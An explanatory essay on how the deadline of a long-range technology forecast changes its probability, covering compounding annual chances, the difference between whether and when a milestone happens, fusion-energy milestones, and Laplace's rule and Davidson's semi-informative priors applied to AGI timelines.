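# How the timespan of a forecast changes the probability of distant technological milestones

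## Why a later deadline raises the probability

Long-range technology forecasting assigns probabilities to technical achievements that may be decades or centuries away. Each forecast pairs an event with a deadline, and the probability depends on both. For example, someone can reasonably think both that people are unlikely to land on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, within fifty years and that they are likely to land there within two hundred, even without believing that the landing will get easier over time.

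A *milestone* is a technological event defined precisely enough to tell whether it has happened and when it first did. "People land on Titan" comes close to that standard, unlike "humanity masters space travel". The *horizon* is the time between making a forecast and its deadline, so a forecast made in 2026 about 2076 has a horizon of fifty years. The *cumulative probability* for a date is the probability that the milestone has happened at least once by then. The *annual chance*, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability that the milestone happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The *median date* is the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone a cumulative probability of 50%.

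The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wanted its authors to use words such as "unlikely" and "likely" consistently, so *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined "unlikely" as a probability of 0–33% and "likely" as 66–100%, with fuzzy boundaries. By these definitions, a forecaster who gives the Titan landing a 25% chance by 2076 is calling it unlikely. If the annual chance stays the same for two centuries, the cumulative probability by 2226 is 68%, which is likely. The 25% is invented, as are all the Titan figures, but any fifty-year probability between about 24% and 33% would also move the landing from "unlikely" to "likely" by 2226.

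### The compounding rule

The easiest way to get from fifty years to two hundred is to work out the probability that nothing happens. Call the annual chance p. The probability that the first year passes without a landing is 1 − p. For two years to pass without one, the first must pass and then the second must too, which gives (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n years the probability of no landing is (1 − p)^n, and whatever remains is the cumulative probability:

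1 − (1 − p)^n

The compounding rule applies only if the annual chance is the same every year, and it works equally well with longer blocks of time. If a forecaster gives the landing a 10% chance within fifty years, the probability of no landing in that block is 0.9. Two hundred years contain four such blocks, so the probability of no landing is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, and the probability of at least one landing is about 34%.

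The probability over all four blocks is about 34.4%, less than the 40% you get by adding four lots of 10%, because each block's 10% applies only if nobody has landed in an earlier one. The first block adds 10 percentage points and leaves 90% of the cases, so the second adds 9. The third adds 8.1 and the fourth about 7.3. The probability would stay at 10% only if the chance of a landing dropped to zero in 2076 and stayed there.

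Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues illustrate both mistakes in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* with a hypothetical 1% chance of nuclear war breaking out each year. Compounding gives a 63.4% chance over a century, whereas adding the yearly figures gives 100% and averaging them gives 1%. Averaging is the more worrying mistake because psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

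The error from adding probabilities depends on the size of the starting probability. Each row uses invented inputs and assumes a constant annual chance.

| Probability within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Time to the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3.9% | about 3,450 years |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | about 329 years |
| 25% | 44% | 68% | about 120 years |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 50 years |

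At 1%, quadrupling the horizon nearly quadruples the probability, so adding the probabilities causes little error, but at 50% adding would give 200%. The table also shows that a long horizon doesn't by itself make a milestone likely, since one that starts at 1% is still very improbable after two centuries.

Earthquake engineers routinely use the same arithmetic. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) publishes maps of the ground shaking that has a 10% probability of being exceeded in fifty years. According to *Earthquake Hazards 201*, a set of technical questions and answers from USGS, that corresponds to an annual chance of about 0.21%, or a "return period" of about 475 years. The agency treats 2% in fifty years and 10% in 250 years as basically the same level of hazard. As in the Titan puzzle, the probabilities differ because the timespans do. USGS also explains that 10% in fifty years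 does not mean 100% in five hundred. It gets 69% from a rule of thumb and puts the true value near 63%, while compounding over ten blocks of fifty years gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

A return period is an average wait, but it is easy to misread as a due date. With an annual chance of 0.21%, the average wait is about 475 years, but the median is about 329, because a minority of very long waits raises the average. A forecaster who says "about once in 475 years" is therefore giving the event roughly a 63% chance of happening within those 475 years.

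All of this assumes that the annual chance stays constant. A forecaster who gives a Titan landing a 10% chance by 2076 should give it more than 34% by 2226 if improving spacecraft make the landing easier, and less than 34% if interest in space fades. The 10% forecast alone is consistent with any probability from 10% to 100% by 2226.

### Why the probability cannot fall

The probability that people land on Titan by 2226 can't be lower than the probability that they land by 2076, whatever the forecaster assumes about progress. Every possible future with a landing by 2076 is also a future with a landing by 2226, and the later date may include others. Even a collapse of civilisation in 2080 would not undo a landing in 2070. The two probabilities can be equal if the forecaster thinks that no first landing can happen between the two dates.

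A forecast can be checked quickly by seeing whether its probability ever falls as the deadline moves later. If it does, the forecast contains an error, whatever the forecaster believes about technology.

The test applies to questions about whether something has happened *by* a date, but not to questions about the state of the world *at* a date. Astronauts first walked on the Moon in 1969, so "people have walked on the Moon" was true in 1990, although nobody walked there that year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes the same distinction in *The Future of Humanity* when he discusses a "posthuman condition", meaning a change in human life as large as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. He notes that the cumulative probability of reaching such a condition only rises with time, but a civilisation that reached it might later fall back. A forecaster could therefore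 give a higher probability to "reached by the year 3000" than to "in place in the year 3000".

The rule constrains only the forecasts that one person makes at one time, so people can still change their minds when they get new evidence. Someone who gives 34% for 2226 today may give 20% for the same year a decade from now, after a run of failed missions.

### Whether and when

So far, we have attributed the low probability for 2076 only to the chance that the landing will happen later. It could also be low because the landing may never happen. A later deadline raises the probability by including later landings, but it doesn't change the chance that there will never be one.

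Wilbur Wright believed that human flight was possible but doubted that it would come soon. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an engineer who had experimented with gliders, Wright (1900) wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". In a 1908 speech in Paris, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The remark survives in several versions, including one that puts flight beyond their lifetimes and another that puts it a thousand years away, so its exact wording is unreliable. But by his own account, he had expected flight to take much longer than it did.

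The two doubts can be written as two factors. The *eventual probability* is the probability that the milestone ever happens. Then:

cumulative probability by a date = eventual probability × probability that the milestone comes by that date, if it ever comes

Moving the deadline later pushes the second factor towards 100%. It leaves the first exactly where it was.

Two forecasters can agree about the next fifty years and still disagree about longer periods. In another example with invented numbers, Ruth and Omar both give a milestone a 10% chance of happening within fifty years. Ruth is sure it will happen eventually and assumes a constant annual chance. Omar suspects it is impossible and gives it only a 20% chance of ever happening, but he thinks that if it is possible, it has an even chance of arriving in each fifty-year block until it does. Over two hundred years, Ruth's probability rises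 to 34% and Omar's to 19%. Over a thousand years, Ruth's reaches 88%, while Omar's stays just under 20%.

Applying the compounding rule directly to a milestone, as Ruth does, means assuming that it will happen eventually. With any constant annual chance above zero, the probability of no landing shrinks towards zero over time, so the cumulative probability approaches 100%. A forecaster who isn't willing to assume this has to set a separate limit below 100% on the cumulative probability.

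Bostrom asks people who dismiss radical technologies to consider whether their scepticism is "really about ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales", and follows up with timespans of 50, 200 and 10,000 years. This is useful because only people who doubt the timing should become less sceptical as the timespan grows.

He also distinguishes between reasons for doubt. If a technology is hard because it requires many steps, each of them feasible, the difficulty is a reason to expect a long wait but not failure. Extra centuries might not help, however, if the technology could work only as one enormously complex system, intolerant of error, that nobody could assemble from separately tested parts or reach by trial and error. The distinction is less clear in practice, because people rarely know in advance that every step is feasible, and one impossible step is enough to block the technology.

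### Why the outcome can be easier to predict than the date

Bostrom argues that a claim about the far future can be more certain than one about the near future. In his example, an hour after a traveller sets out, it may be very hard to say where she is, yet easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours. Her arrival by then depends on much less than her position along the way, which varies with traffic and her choice of road.

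The date of a technological milestone may depend on who pays for the work, which approach a laboratory tries first, and luck, while whether it ever happens may depend on what physical law permits and whether people keep trying. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a strong form of this idea. It holds that if scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In a footnote, he compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. The way one pours determines where the piles form and how fast they grow, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

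Tetlock and colleagues argue, by contrast, that predictability usually declines with time, although the rate of decline varies a great deal by topic. The two positions are closer than they look, because their own example of a reasonable long-range judgment also involves knowing more about the outcome than about its date. A structural engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope and the soil. A higher probability also doesn't necessarily make a forecast more certain. In moving from 10% to 34%, the Titan forecaster has become less sure of what the world will look like at the deadline, since 34% is closer to an even bet. Under the same constant annual chance, the probability of a landing would take more than 1,400 years to reach 95%.

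The traveller's case is also easier than the forecaster's because everyone knows that her destination exists and that a road leads there. For a technology, that is often in dispute. The Completion Conjecture would settle the matter if it were true, but Bostrom presents it as a conjecture and lists the ways it could fail. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Another might be within reach and still never be developed, even though research continued. Or research might end, in which case the conjecture's condition would not hold.

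The conjecture is also about capabilities, while many of the milestones that people ask about require someone to use those capabilities. Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. For example, people could acquire everything they need to land on Titan and never go there.

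## Defining the milestone and asking whether it can ever happen

Forecasts for 2076 and 2226 are comparable only if both concern the same event, and loose wording makes it easy to switch events without noticing. "Fusion power works" could mean that a laboratory has got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put in, that a customer has bought some fusion electricity, or that fusion supplies a tenth of the world's electricity. A forecaster who thinks of the laboratory result for 2076 and the one-tenth share for 2226 may even give the later date a lower probability, although a single milestone cannot be less likely to have been reached by 2226 than by 2076.

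### Three fusion milestones

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Heating the fuel to the extreme temperatures required takes energy, so physicists judge an experiment by its *gain*, the energy that comes out divided by the energy that goes in. The energy going in can be measured at several points. Wurzel and Hsu's *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) defines *scientific gain* as the fusion energy divided by the heating energy that reaches the plasma (the hot fuel) or the target holding it. *Wall-plug gain* divides the fusion energy by all the electricity the experiment draws from the grid. *Engineering gain* applies to a power plant, and divides the electricity it delivers to the grid by the electricity it uses to run itself.

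Wurzel and Hsu (2025) report in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that scientific gain first exceeded 1 on 5 December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser facility in California, reached 1.5. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, gives the record as 4.13, set on 7 April 2025, when the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 8.6 megajoules, about enough to run an electric kettle for an hour. A Russian-language news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (November 2026), still gives 8.6 megajoules as the record. Tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, have never reached a scientific gain of 1. Their best result is 0.64, from the JET machine in Britain in 1997.

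The laboratory milestone has therefore already happened, and its probability is 100% at both deadlines. A power plant needs a much higher gain. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) expect the lasers in a fusion plant to turn about 10% of their electricity into useful heating, so a scientific gain of 4.13 would give a wall-plug gain of only 0.41. They estimate that practical laser fusion needs a scientific gain of about 100.

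The date when the National Ignition Facility (NIF) achieved ignition depends on the definition. By one definition, ignition happens when the hot centre of the fuel starts a burn that spreads outwards, which NIF achieved on 8 August 2021. The US National Academies' definition requires more fusion energy than laser energy, which NIF did not achieve until December 2022. A forecast of "ignition by the end of 2021" would have been right under the first definition and wrong under the second.

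Stanciuc (2026), in *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*, puts private investment in fusion above $13 billion, but no company has yet sold electricity from fusion or shown that it can generate power on a commercial scale. The American company Helion Energy has the most ambitious schedule, but it has changed both its dates and the wording of its goals. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion once expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate "net electricity", meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Its stated goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only turning some fusion energy into electricity. Helion also used to say that its first commercial plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now says the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the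 phrase.

Pacific Fusion, a competitor, is aiming for a different milestone, "net facility gain", by 2030. This means releasing more fusion energy than the machine initially stored, which is possible without generating any electricity.

A forecaster might count the first sale of fusion power as having happened once a customer has paid for electricity from a fusion plant that, over twelve consecutive months, delivered more electricity to the grid than it drew. The twelve-month requirement excludes brief demonstrations, and the net-supply requirement excludes plants that use more grid power than they deliver. A forecaster could reasonably choose a looser rule, as long as the same rule applies in 2076 and 2226.

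Fusion is even further from supplying a tenth of world electricity, since its share today is zero. The MIT Energy Initiative's *The Role of Fusion in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (2024) models a world that limits warming to 1.5°C. Fusion's share in 2100 ranges from less than 10% to about half, depending on what the plants cost to build, so the assumed cost alone determines whether fusion reaches the milestone this century in the model. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025) includes related MIT modelling for the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which fusion generates 375 terawatt-hours in 2050 and nearly 25,000 in 2100, more than sixty times as much. Both results are conditional on fusion plants becoming available at a given cost, and a forecaster still has to estimate the probability of that.

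The three milestones need three separate curves, two of which are logically linked. Fusion can't supply a tenth of the world's electricity before somebody has generated any for use, so under a sensible definition of the first sale, the curve for the tenth can never rise above the curve for the sale. Both could in principle happen without laboratory gain. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) show that a machine with a scientific gain of only 0.5 could produce net electricity if it converted 95% of the energy leaving the plasma into electricity and 90% of its input electricity back into heating. Most of the energy would circulate, and the fusion reactions would supply the surplus. Helion's case for its design also depends on very efficient recovery.

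A definition that has to last two centuries also needs terms whose meaning will stay stable. A price limit in dollars is risky, because inflation will change its meaning and the dollar may not exist in 2226. Words such as "commercial" and "practical" are worse, since each generation sets its own standard for them. A share of world electricity is more stable, but if the world generates five times as much electricity in 2226, supplying a tenth of it will take five times as much fusion. A fixed number of terawatt-hours is better for someone who cares about the amount of fusion. Scope also affects the forecast. AI researchers, for example, give much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. One way to test a definition is to ask whether a stranger in 2226, with only the definition and good historical records, could tell whether the milestone had happened.

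### Happened, still in use, or merely feasible

As with walking on the Moon, it matters whether a fusion forecast is about an event or a state of affairs. "Fusion has supplied a tenth of the world's electricity in at least one year" describes an event, while "fusion supplies a tenth of the world's electricity in 2226" describes a state, whose probability can be lower for later dates.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a small example of the difference between reaching a milestone and being able to repeat it. Its director reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) that increasing damage to the optics has led to a temporary limit on laser energy. The record of April 2025 stands whether or not NIF could repeat the experiment today.

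To forecast a state, a forecaster needs one more factor:

probability of the state at a date = cumulative probability by that date × probability that the state still holds then, if the milestone has happened

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fusion has a 20% chance of reaching a tenth of the world's electricity supply by 2076 and a 60% chance by 2226. If it gets there by 2076, it very probably still holds that share in 2076, say with a probability of 90%. If it gets there by 2226, a cheaper source may well have replaced it by then, so the probability that it still holds that share in 2226 is 25%. The probability of the event (reaching a tenth by the given year) triples from 20% to 60%, while the probability of the state (holding that share in the given year) falls from 18% to 15%. Both forecasts are correct, but the 20% and the 15% aren't comparable because one is for the event and the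 other is for the state.

"Feasible" causes a similar confusion. A fusion plant is either physically possible or it isn't, whatever the date. People who say "feasible by 2076" usually mean that by then engineers will have a workable design, be able to build the plant at a bearable cost, or have built it. These outcomes have very different probabilities. Bostrom recommends studying feasibility through what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses established physics and computer simulation to work out the properties of systems that nobody can yet build. He thinks it is arguably the best method available, though he doesn't expect it to settle every case. A favourable result would raise the probability that a milestone can happen, but wouldn't show when anyone would pay for it.

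Forecasters also need to say whether they are assuming that research continues, because this can change the estimate. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would exist by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and got 0.4%. Five of the ten were for avoiding derailment by regulation, delays caused by AI, war, pandemics and economic depression, and these multiply to about 38%. Assuming that nothing derails the work, the forecast rises to about 1.1%. Over two centuries the gap is likely to be wider, because a collapse that halts research has more time to happen.

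### Reasons a milestone might never happen

Only a permanent obstacle can keep the probability of ever reaching a milestone below 100%, because a temporary one just delays the milestone. The permanent obstacle could be a physical limit, a lack of demand, a prohibition or a better alternative.

Physical limits are the most durable. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) derive one for deuterium and tritium by comparing the power that fusion returns to the plasma with the power that the plasma loses as radiation. Below about 50 million degrees Celsius, the losses are greater, so the reaction can't sustain itself. Both quantities grow with the square of the fuel's density, so density cancels out and compressing the fuel doesn't lower the threshold. This limit hasn't stopped fusion research, because machines can get hot enough, and the centre of NIF's fuel has reached more than four times that temperature. But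 the limit rules out a self-sustaining reaction in cooler fuel, whatever the container, as long as the derivation's assumptions hold.

Lack of demand is a weaker reason for saying "never", since a product that nobody wants in 2076 may sell in 2150. It matters much more for whether fusion ever supplies a tenth of the world's electricity than for whether it makes a first sale. One enthusiastic government or company could buy the first fusion electricity at a very high price, but to supply a tenth of the world's electricity, fusion would have to compete on cost in many countries for decades.

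A prohibition has to be nearly universal and nearly permanent to lower the eventual probability by much. In 1958, American physicists began work on Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. A treaty banned nuclear explosions in space in 1963, and the project ended in 1965. Nobody has ever built such a ship. Sixty years of abandonment is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build one in the next fifty years, but it is much weaker evidence about the next two hundred.

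A milestone can fail to happen because other technologies take its place, even if no one decides against it. If solar panels and batteries become cheap enough everywhere, fusion may reach its first sale but never its tenth sale. A very long horizon doesn't necessarily make the milestone likely, because the alternatives have just as long to improve.

If one gives each of these obstacles a probability and multiplies, the answer depends heavily on how many factors one lists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that their framework is "almost fated to produce low odds" because it multiplies ten probabilities. They warn in particular against overlooking parallel paths to the same result and against estimating each step as though the earlier steps had not happened. For instance, government approval of fusion plants is more likely in a world where the plants already work well and cheaply than it seems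 today.

### What the completion conjecture supports

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, if true, would remove some of these obstacles, provided that research continues. Bostrom argues that a capability nobody is funding might still arrive, either because researchers stumble on an indirect route to it or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

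Abandoned technologies that once looked possible don't refute the conjecture, because it has no deadline and any of them can count as one that people haven't obtained yet. Examples include Project Orion and the Hyperloop, a 2013 proposal to move passengers through low-pressure tubes. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, development of the Hyperloop has largely ceased. The conjecture also covers basic capabilities, not particular machines. If a different rocket can carry heavy loads to Saturn quickly, people will have the capability without ever building Orion.

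Historical evidence can't easily refute the conjecture, but for the same reason it can't support it much. The conjecture's usefulness to a forecaster depends on how the milestone is worded. It gives some reason to expect that people will one day be able to generate electricity from fusion, if physics allows it and research continues. It gives hardly any reason to expect that fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity, which depends on what people choose to use, or that a specific reactor design will succeed. In general, the more specific the technology a milestone names, the less the conjecture can raise the probability that the milestone is ever reached.

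### Unseen routes and unseen obstacles

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed as a "law" that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. The essayist Gwern supports this in *Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths* by arguing that a technology fails only if every route to it fails. Critics tend to pick one design, find a step that looks hopeless, and dismiss the whole goal. Someone who told the Wright brothers that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird would have been right, but wrong to conclude that people couldn't fly.

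Helion's route to fusion could fail without ruling out the others. Neuhauser describes two papers by plasma physicists that question Helion's approach. Timothée Nicolas concluded that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner found that a power plant probably can't keep the fuel's ions much hotter than its electrons, which Helion's design requires. Helion disputes both conclusions. If the critics are right, they have a strong case against the company's approach, but the National Ignition Facility and the tokamaks don't rely on that temperature difference. World Nuclear News' *Fusion entering implementation phase, says Grossi* reports that more than 160 fusion devices are operating, under construction or planned.

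Gwern accepts two kinds of argument against a technology as a whole. One is a proof from physical law that covers every design. A proof against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), for example, would have to show that the brain loses the relevant information within minutes or hours of death. The other is a bottleneck, a step that every design must pass and that has only one plausible method. The assumptions behind a proof still need checking. The 50-million-degree limit depends on the assumption that ions and electrons are equally hot. Helion hopes to avoid that condition, but Lackner thinks it can't.

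The opposing argument is that obstacles can be as hard to imagine as routes. A general article on technological forecasting on the discussion site LessWrong warns that a detailed story about the future can fail at any of its details, and that exponential growth looks the same as the early part of a curve that later flattens. The Hyperloop is a good example because its developers did look for other routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that every company abandoned all three original elements (air bearings, overland vacuum tubes and the reuse of existing rights of way), but development largely ceased anyway.

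Neither argument wins in general. What matters is whether the routes can fail independently. Suppose that a technology has five possible routes, each with a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is 67%. Now suppose there is also a 40% chance of some obstacle that blocks every route, such as a cost that no design can avoid. The chance of success drops to 60% of 67%, or about 40%. With twenty routes it rises to 59%, but no number of routes can take it above 60%. (All of these figures are invented.)

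Many of fusion's 160 devices use the same fuel and would face the same competition from other sources of electricity, so together they offer far fewer than 160 independent chances of success. Counting separate approaches is more informative than counting devices. A forecaster should also set aside some probability for a shared obstacle that nobody has identified, though how much is a matter of judgment. A working example in nature, such as birds for flight or the Sun for fusion, helps to rule out an obstacle in the underlying physics, but it doesn't show that people can build a machine worth paying for.

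### Combining whether with when

The probability that a milestone happens by a given date is the probability that it ever happens multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it happens by that date. For example, suppose a hypothetical milestone has a 60% chance of ever happening. If it does happen, there is a 25% chance that it happens by 2076 and an 80% chance that it happens by 2226. The cumulative probabilities are then 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% by 2076 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% by 2226. The milestone is unlikely by the first date and about as likely as not by the second, though there is still a 40% chance that it never happens.

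The table shows how different doubts change this forecast. The inputs are invented, and the shares in the last two rows come from a smooth curve through the original 25% and 80%.

| Forecaster's view | Eventual probability | Share reached by 2076 | Share reached by 2226 | Probability by 2076 | Probability by 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 25% | 80% | 15% | 48% |
| Half as likely to be possible | 30% | 25% | 80% | 7.5% | 24% |
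| Everything happens 25 years later | 60% | 11% | 74% | 7% | 44% |
| Everything takes twice as long | 60% | 11% | 49% | 7% | 29% |

Doubt about possibility halves both probabilities, so the later one is still 3.2 times the earlier one. A 25-year delay also roughly halves the probability for 2076, but it barely affects the one for 2226, because most of the postponed arrivals still come before then. A slower pace lowers the later probability more than a fixed delay does, so the rule that doubt about timing mostly lowers the earlier probability is only approximate, though it becomes more accurate as the horizon grows. Given enough time, the two forecasters who doubt only the timing return to 60%, while the one who doubts the possibility never goes above 30%.

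All three doubters give 7% or 7.5% for 2076, so that figure alone doesn't show what they disagree about. Asking each for the eventual probability as well would reveal it.

People may be better at judging whether a milestone can happen than when it will. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern argues that forecasters are often surprisingly good at identifying what is possible and desirable, but far worse at predicting the date. The essay is mainly about technology startups, whose ideas usually need years or decades, so it is weak evidence about a milestone that might take until 2226.

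A long wait should also lower the eventual probability. In the starting case, the forecaster gives a 15% chance that the milestone happens by 2076, 45% that it happens later and 40% that it never happens. If it hasn't happened by 2076, only the last two possibilities remain, and the eventual probability falls from 60% to 53% (45 ÷ 85). The drop is small after fifty years because the forecaster had expected a long wait even if the technology was possible.

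## Finding a starting rate from past cases and past failures

The Titan and fusion calculations started from invented probabilities, but a real forecaster has to base the first number on evidence. If nobody has reached the milestone yet, the forecaster can usually estimate an annual chance from either how long similar projects took or how long people have already worked on this one without success. The two estimates often differ widely, and each method is easy to misuse on its own.

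### Laplace's rule for a run of failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the *rule of succession*, also applies to a run of failures. Suppose researchers have spent seventy years trying to build some machine, roughly as long as physicists have worked on fusion power, and it still doesn't exist. To apply his rule, we assume that the chance of success is the same every year, and that before the work began, every value of that chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

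*Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a LessWrong introduction to the rule, uses billiard balls to avoid the calculus. You roll a ball along a table and mark where it stops. The distance from the left-hand end to the mark, as a share of the table's length, stands for the unknown annual chance of success. You then roll one more ball for each year of work, and a year counts as a success if its ball stops to the left of the mark. If there are seventy failures in a row, the first ball is the leftmost of 71. Each ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the probability of seventy failures in a row is 1/71. In general, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), so the probability of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).

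Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that m more years of failure follow the n that have already happened, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). What remains is the probability of success within the next m years:

m/(n + m + 1)

After seventy failed years, the chance of success next year is 1/72. The chance within fifty years is 50/121, or 41%, and the chance within two hundred years is 200/271, or 74%.

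Compounding the 41% over four blocks of fifty years would give 88% for two hundred years. Laplace's rule gives less because the annual chance is unknown. Each further block of failure is evidence that the chance is low, so the later blocks add less than they would if the chance were known and constant.

### Why the rule is too generous

The rule gives implausibly high probabilities of success for an ambitious project that is just beginning. With n = 0, the chance of success is 1/2 in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, within ten years. Tom Davidson, who studied the rule while forecasting AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives two more examples of its flaws in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. In 1950, just after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within the year. In 2003, it would have given the Gherkin,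 a new London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

The estimate starts so high that it is still too high after seventy years of failure have lowered it a lot.

Like the compounding rule, Laplace's rule assumes that success will come eventually, however long the failures have lasted. It also starts from the unrealistic assumption that success is likely almost immediately, which has a large effect once a forecaster allows that success may never come. Suppose, as an illustration, that a forecaster initially gave a 10% chance that the machine is impossible and used Laplace's rule for the other 90%. Seventy straight failures had only a 1/71 chance under Laplace's rule, but were certain if the machine is impossible. The failures therefore raise the probability that it is impossible from 10% to 89%. Including this modest initial doubt lowers the chance of success within two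 hundred years from 74% to about 8%.

A smaller problem is that the answer depends on how one divides time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Her assistant treats it as ten trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a version that doesn't depend on the unit, in which the probability of no success in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). For the seventy-year project this gives 42% and 74%, almost the same as before, because the choice of unit matters much less when the record is long. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their version is as overoptimistic as the original when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

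Laplace's rule is reasonable when the length of the record is the main evidence available. Davidson suggests the survival of Christianity as an example, since the best reason to expect it to last a long time is that it already has. The rule works badly for a month-old building, because it implies that the building will stand for about another month, when buildings usually stand for decades. Ambitious technologies are more like the building, because even in the first year of work people know something about how long such projects take.

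### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but replaced its 50% starting probability. His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021) applied the modified rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. A *prior* is a probability held before looking at some body of evidence. Davidson called his priors "semi-informative" because they draw on general knowledge about research projects but not on the details of AGI research. Open Philanthropy also published the full version, with the sensitivity tests.

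The most important input is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of serious work succeeds. If that chance is 1/k, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(n + k). Laplace's rule is the special case where k is 2. For a longer period, one multiplies the chances of failure year by year, and nearly everything cancels, leaving a probability of success within m years of

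m/(n + m + k − 1)

When k is much larger than n, the answer depends mostly on what the forecaster believed at the start, rather than on the record of failure, which matters most when n is much larger than k.

A second input, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the first-trial probability. The formula above uses a value of 1. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. The annual chance then falls to 1/150 with a value of 1, to 1/600 with 0.1, and only to 1/105 with 10. Davidson thought 1/150 was the most sensible of these results, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

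#### When to start counting

The forecaster also has to decide when the failures began. Davidson mostly counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, that gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 2000, when computers roughly as powerful as a brain first became affordable, gives 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to avoid work, gives 0.2%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the twentieth century. Weighting each year by how much technology advanced in it, as in Open Philanthropy's full report, raises the probability to 5%.

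For other technologies the starting date can matter more. Jason Crawford argues in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that an invention can't happen before it is technically possible and has a market, which is a good reason not to count earlier years as failures. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, because nobody had a light enough engine until about 1880. Someone applying Laplace's rule to flight in 1900 and counting from 1500, around the time Leonardo da Vinci was sketching flying machines, would have had 400 failed years and given less than a 1% chance of success by 1903. Counting from 1888, they would have had twelve failed years and given 19%. The second estimate looks much better only because we now know that the engine was the missing piece, which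 was still a matter of opinion in 1900.

#### Choosing the reference classes

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability for AGI from four reference classes, deliberately including some that suggest high values and some that suggest low ones.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | most |
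| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | some |
| Other major technologies that research fields are working towards | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The first class is based on the many goals that science and engineering have reached within decades. Davidson thought it unreasonable to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in a hundred years of sustained effort, and he derived the 1/3000 figure from that.

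The next class supports a lower rate. He counted only two past developments that had transformed work and society to a comparable degree, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. With only two in ten thousand years, another in any given year would be extremely unlikely. But he assumed that such developments are more likely in years when technology in general is advancing faster, which raises the limit to 1/130.

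The third class is a check on the method. Researchers are pursuing many exciting technologies at once, and giving each a generous chance of success would imply far more breakthroughs per decade than have occurred in recent decades. The conjectures are included because AGI might depend on a single deep insight, as a proof sometimes does, but Davidson doubted that developing AGI was much like proving a conjecture.

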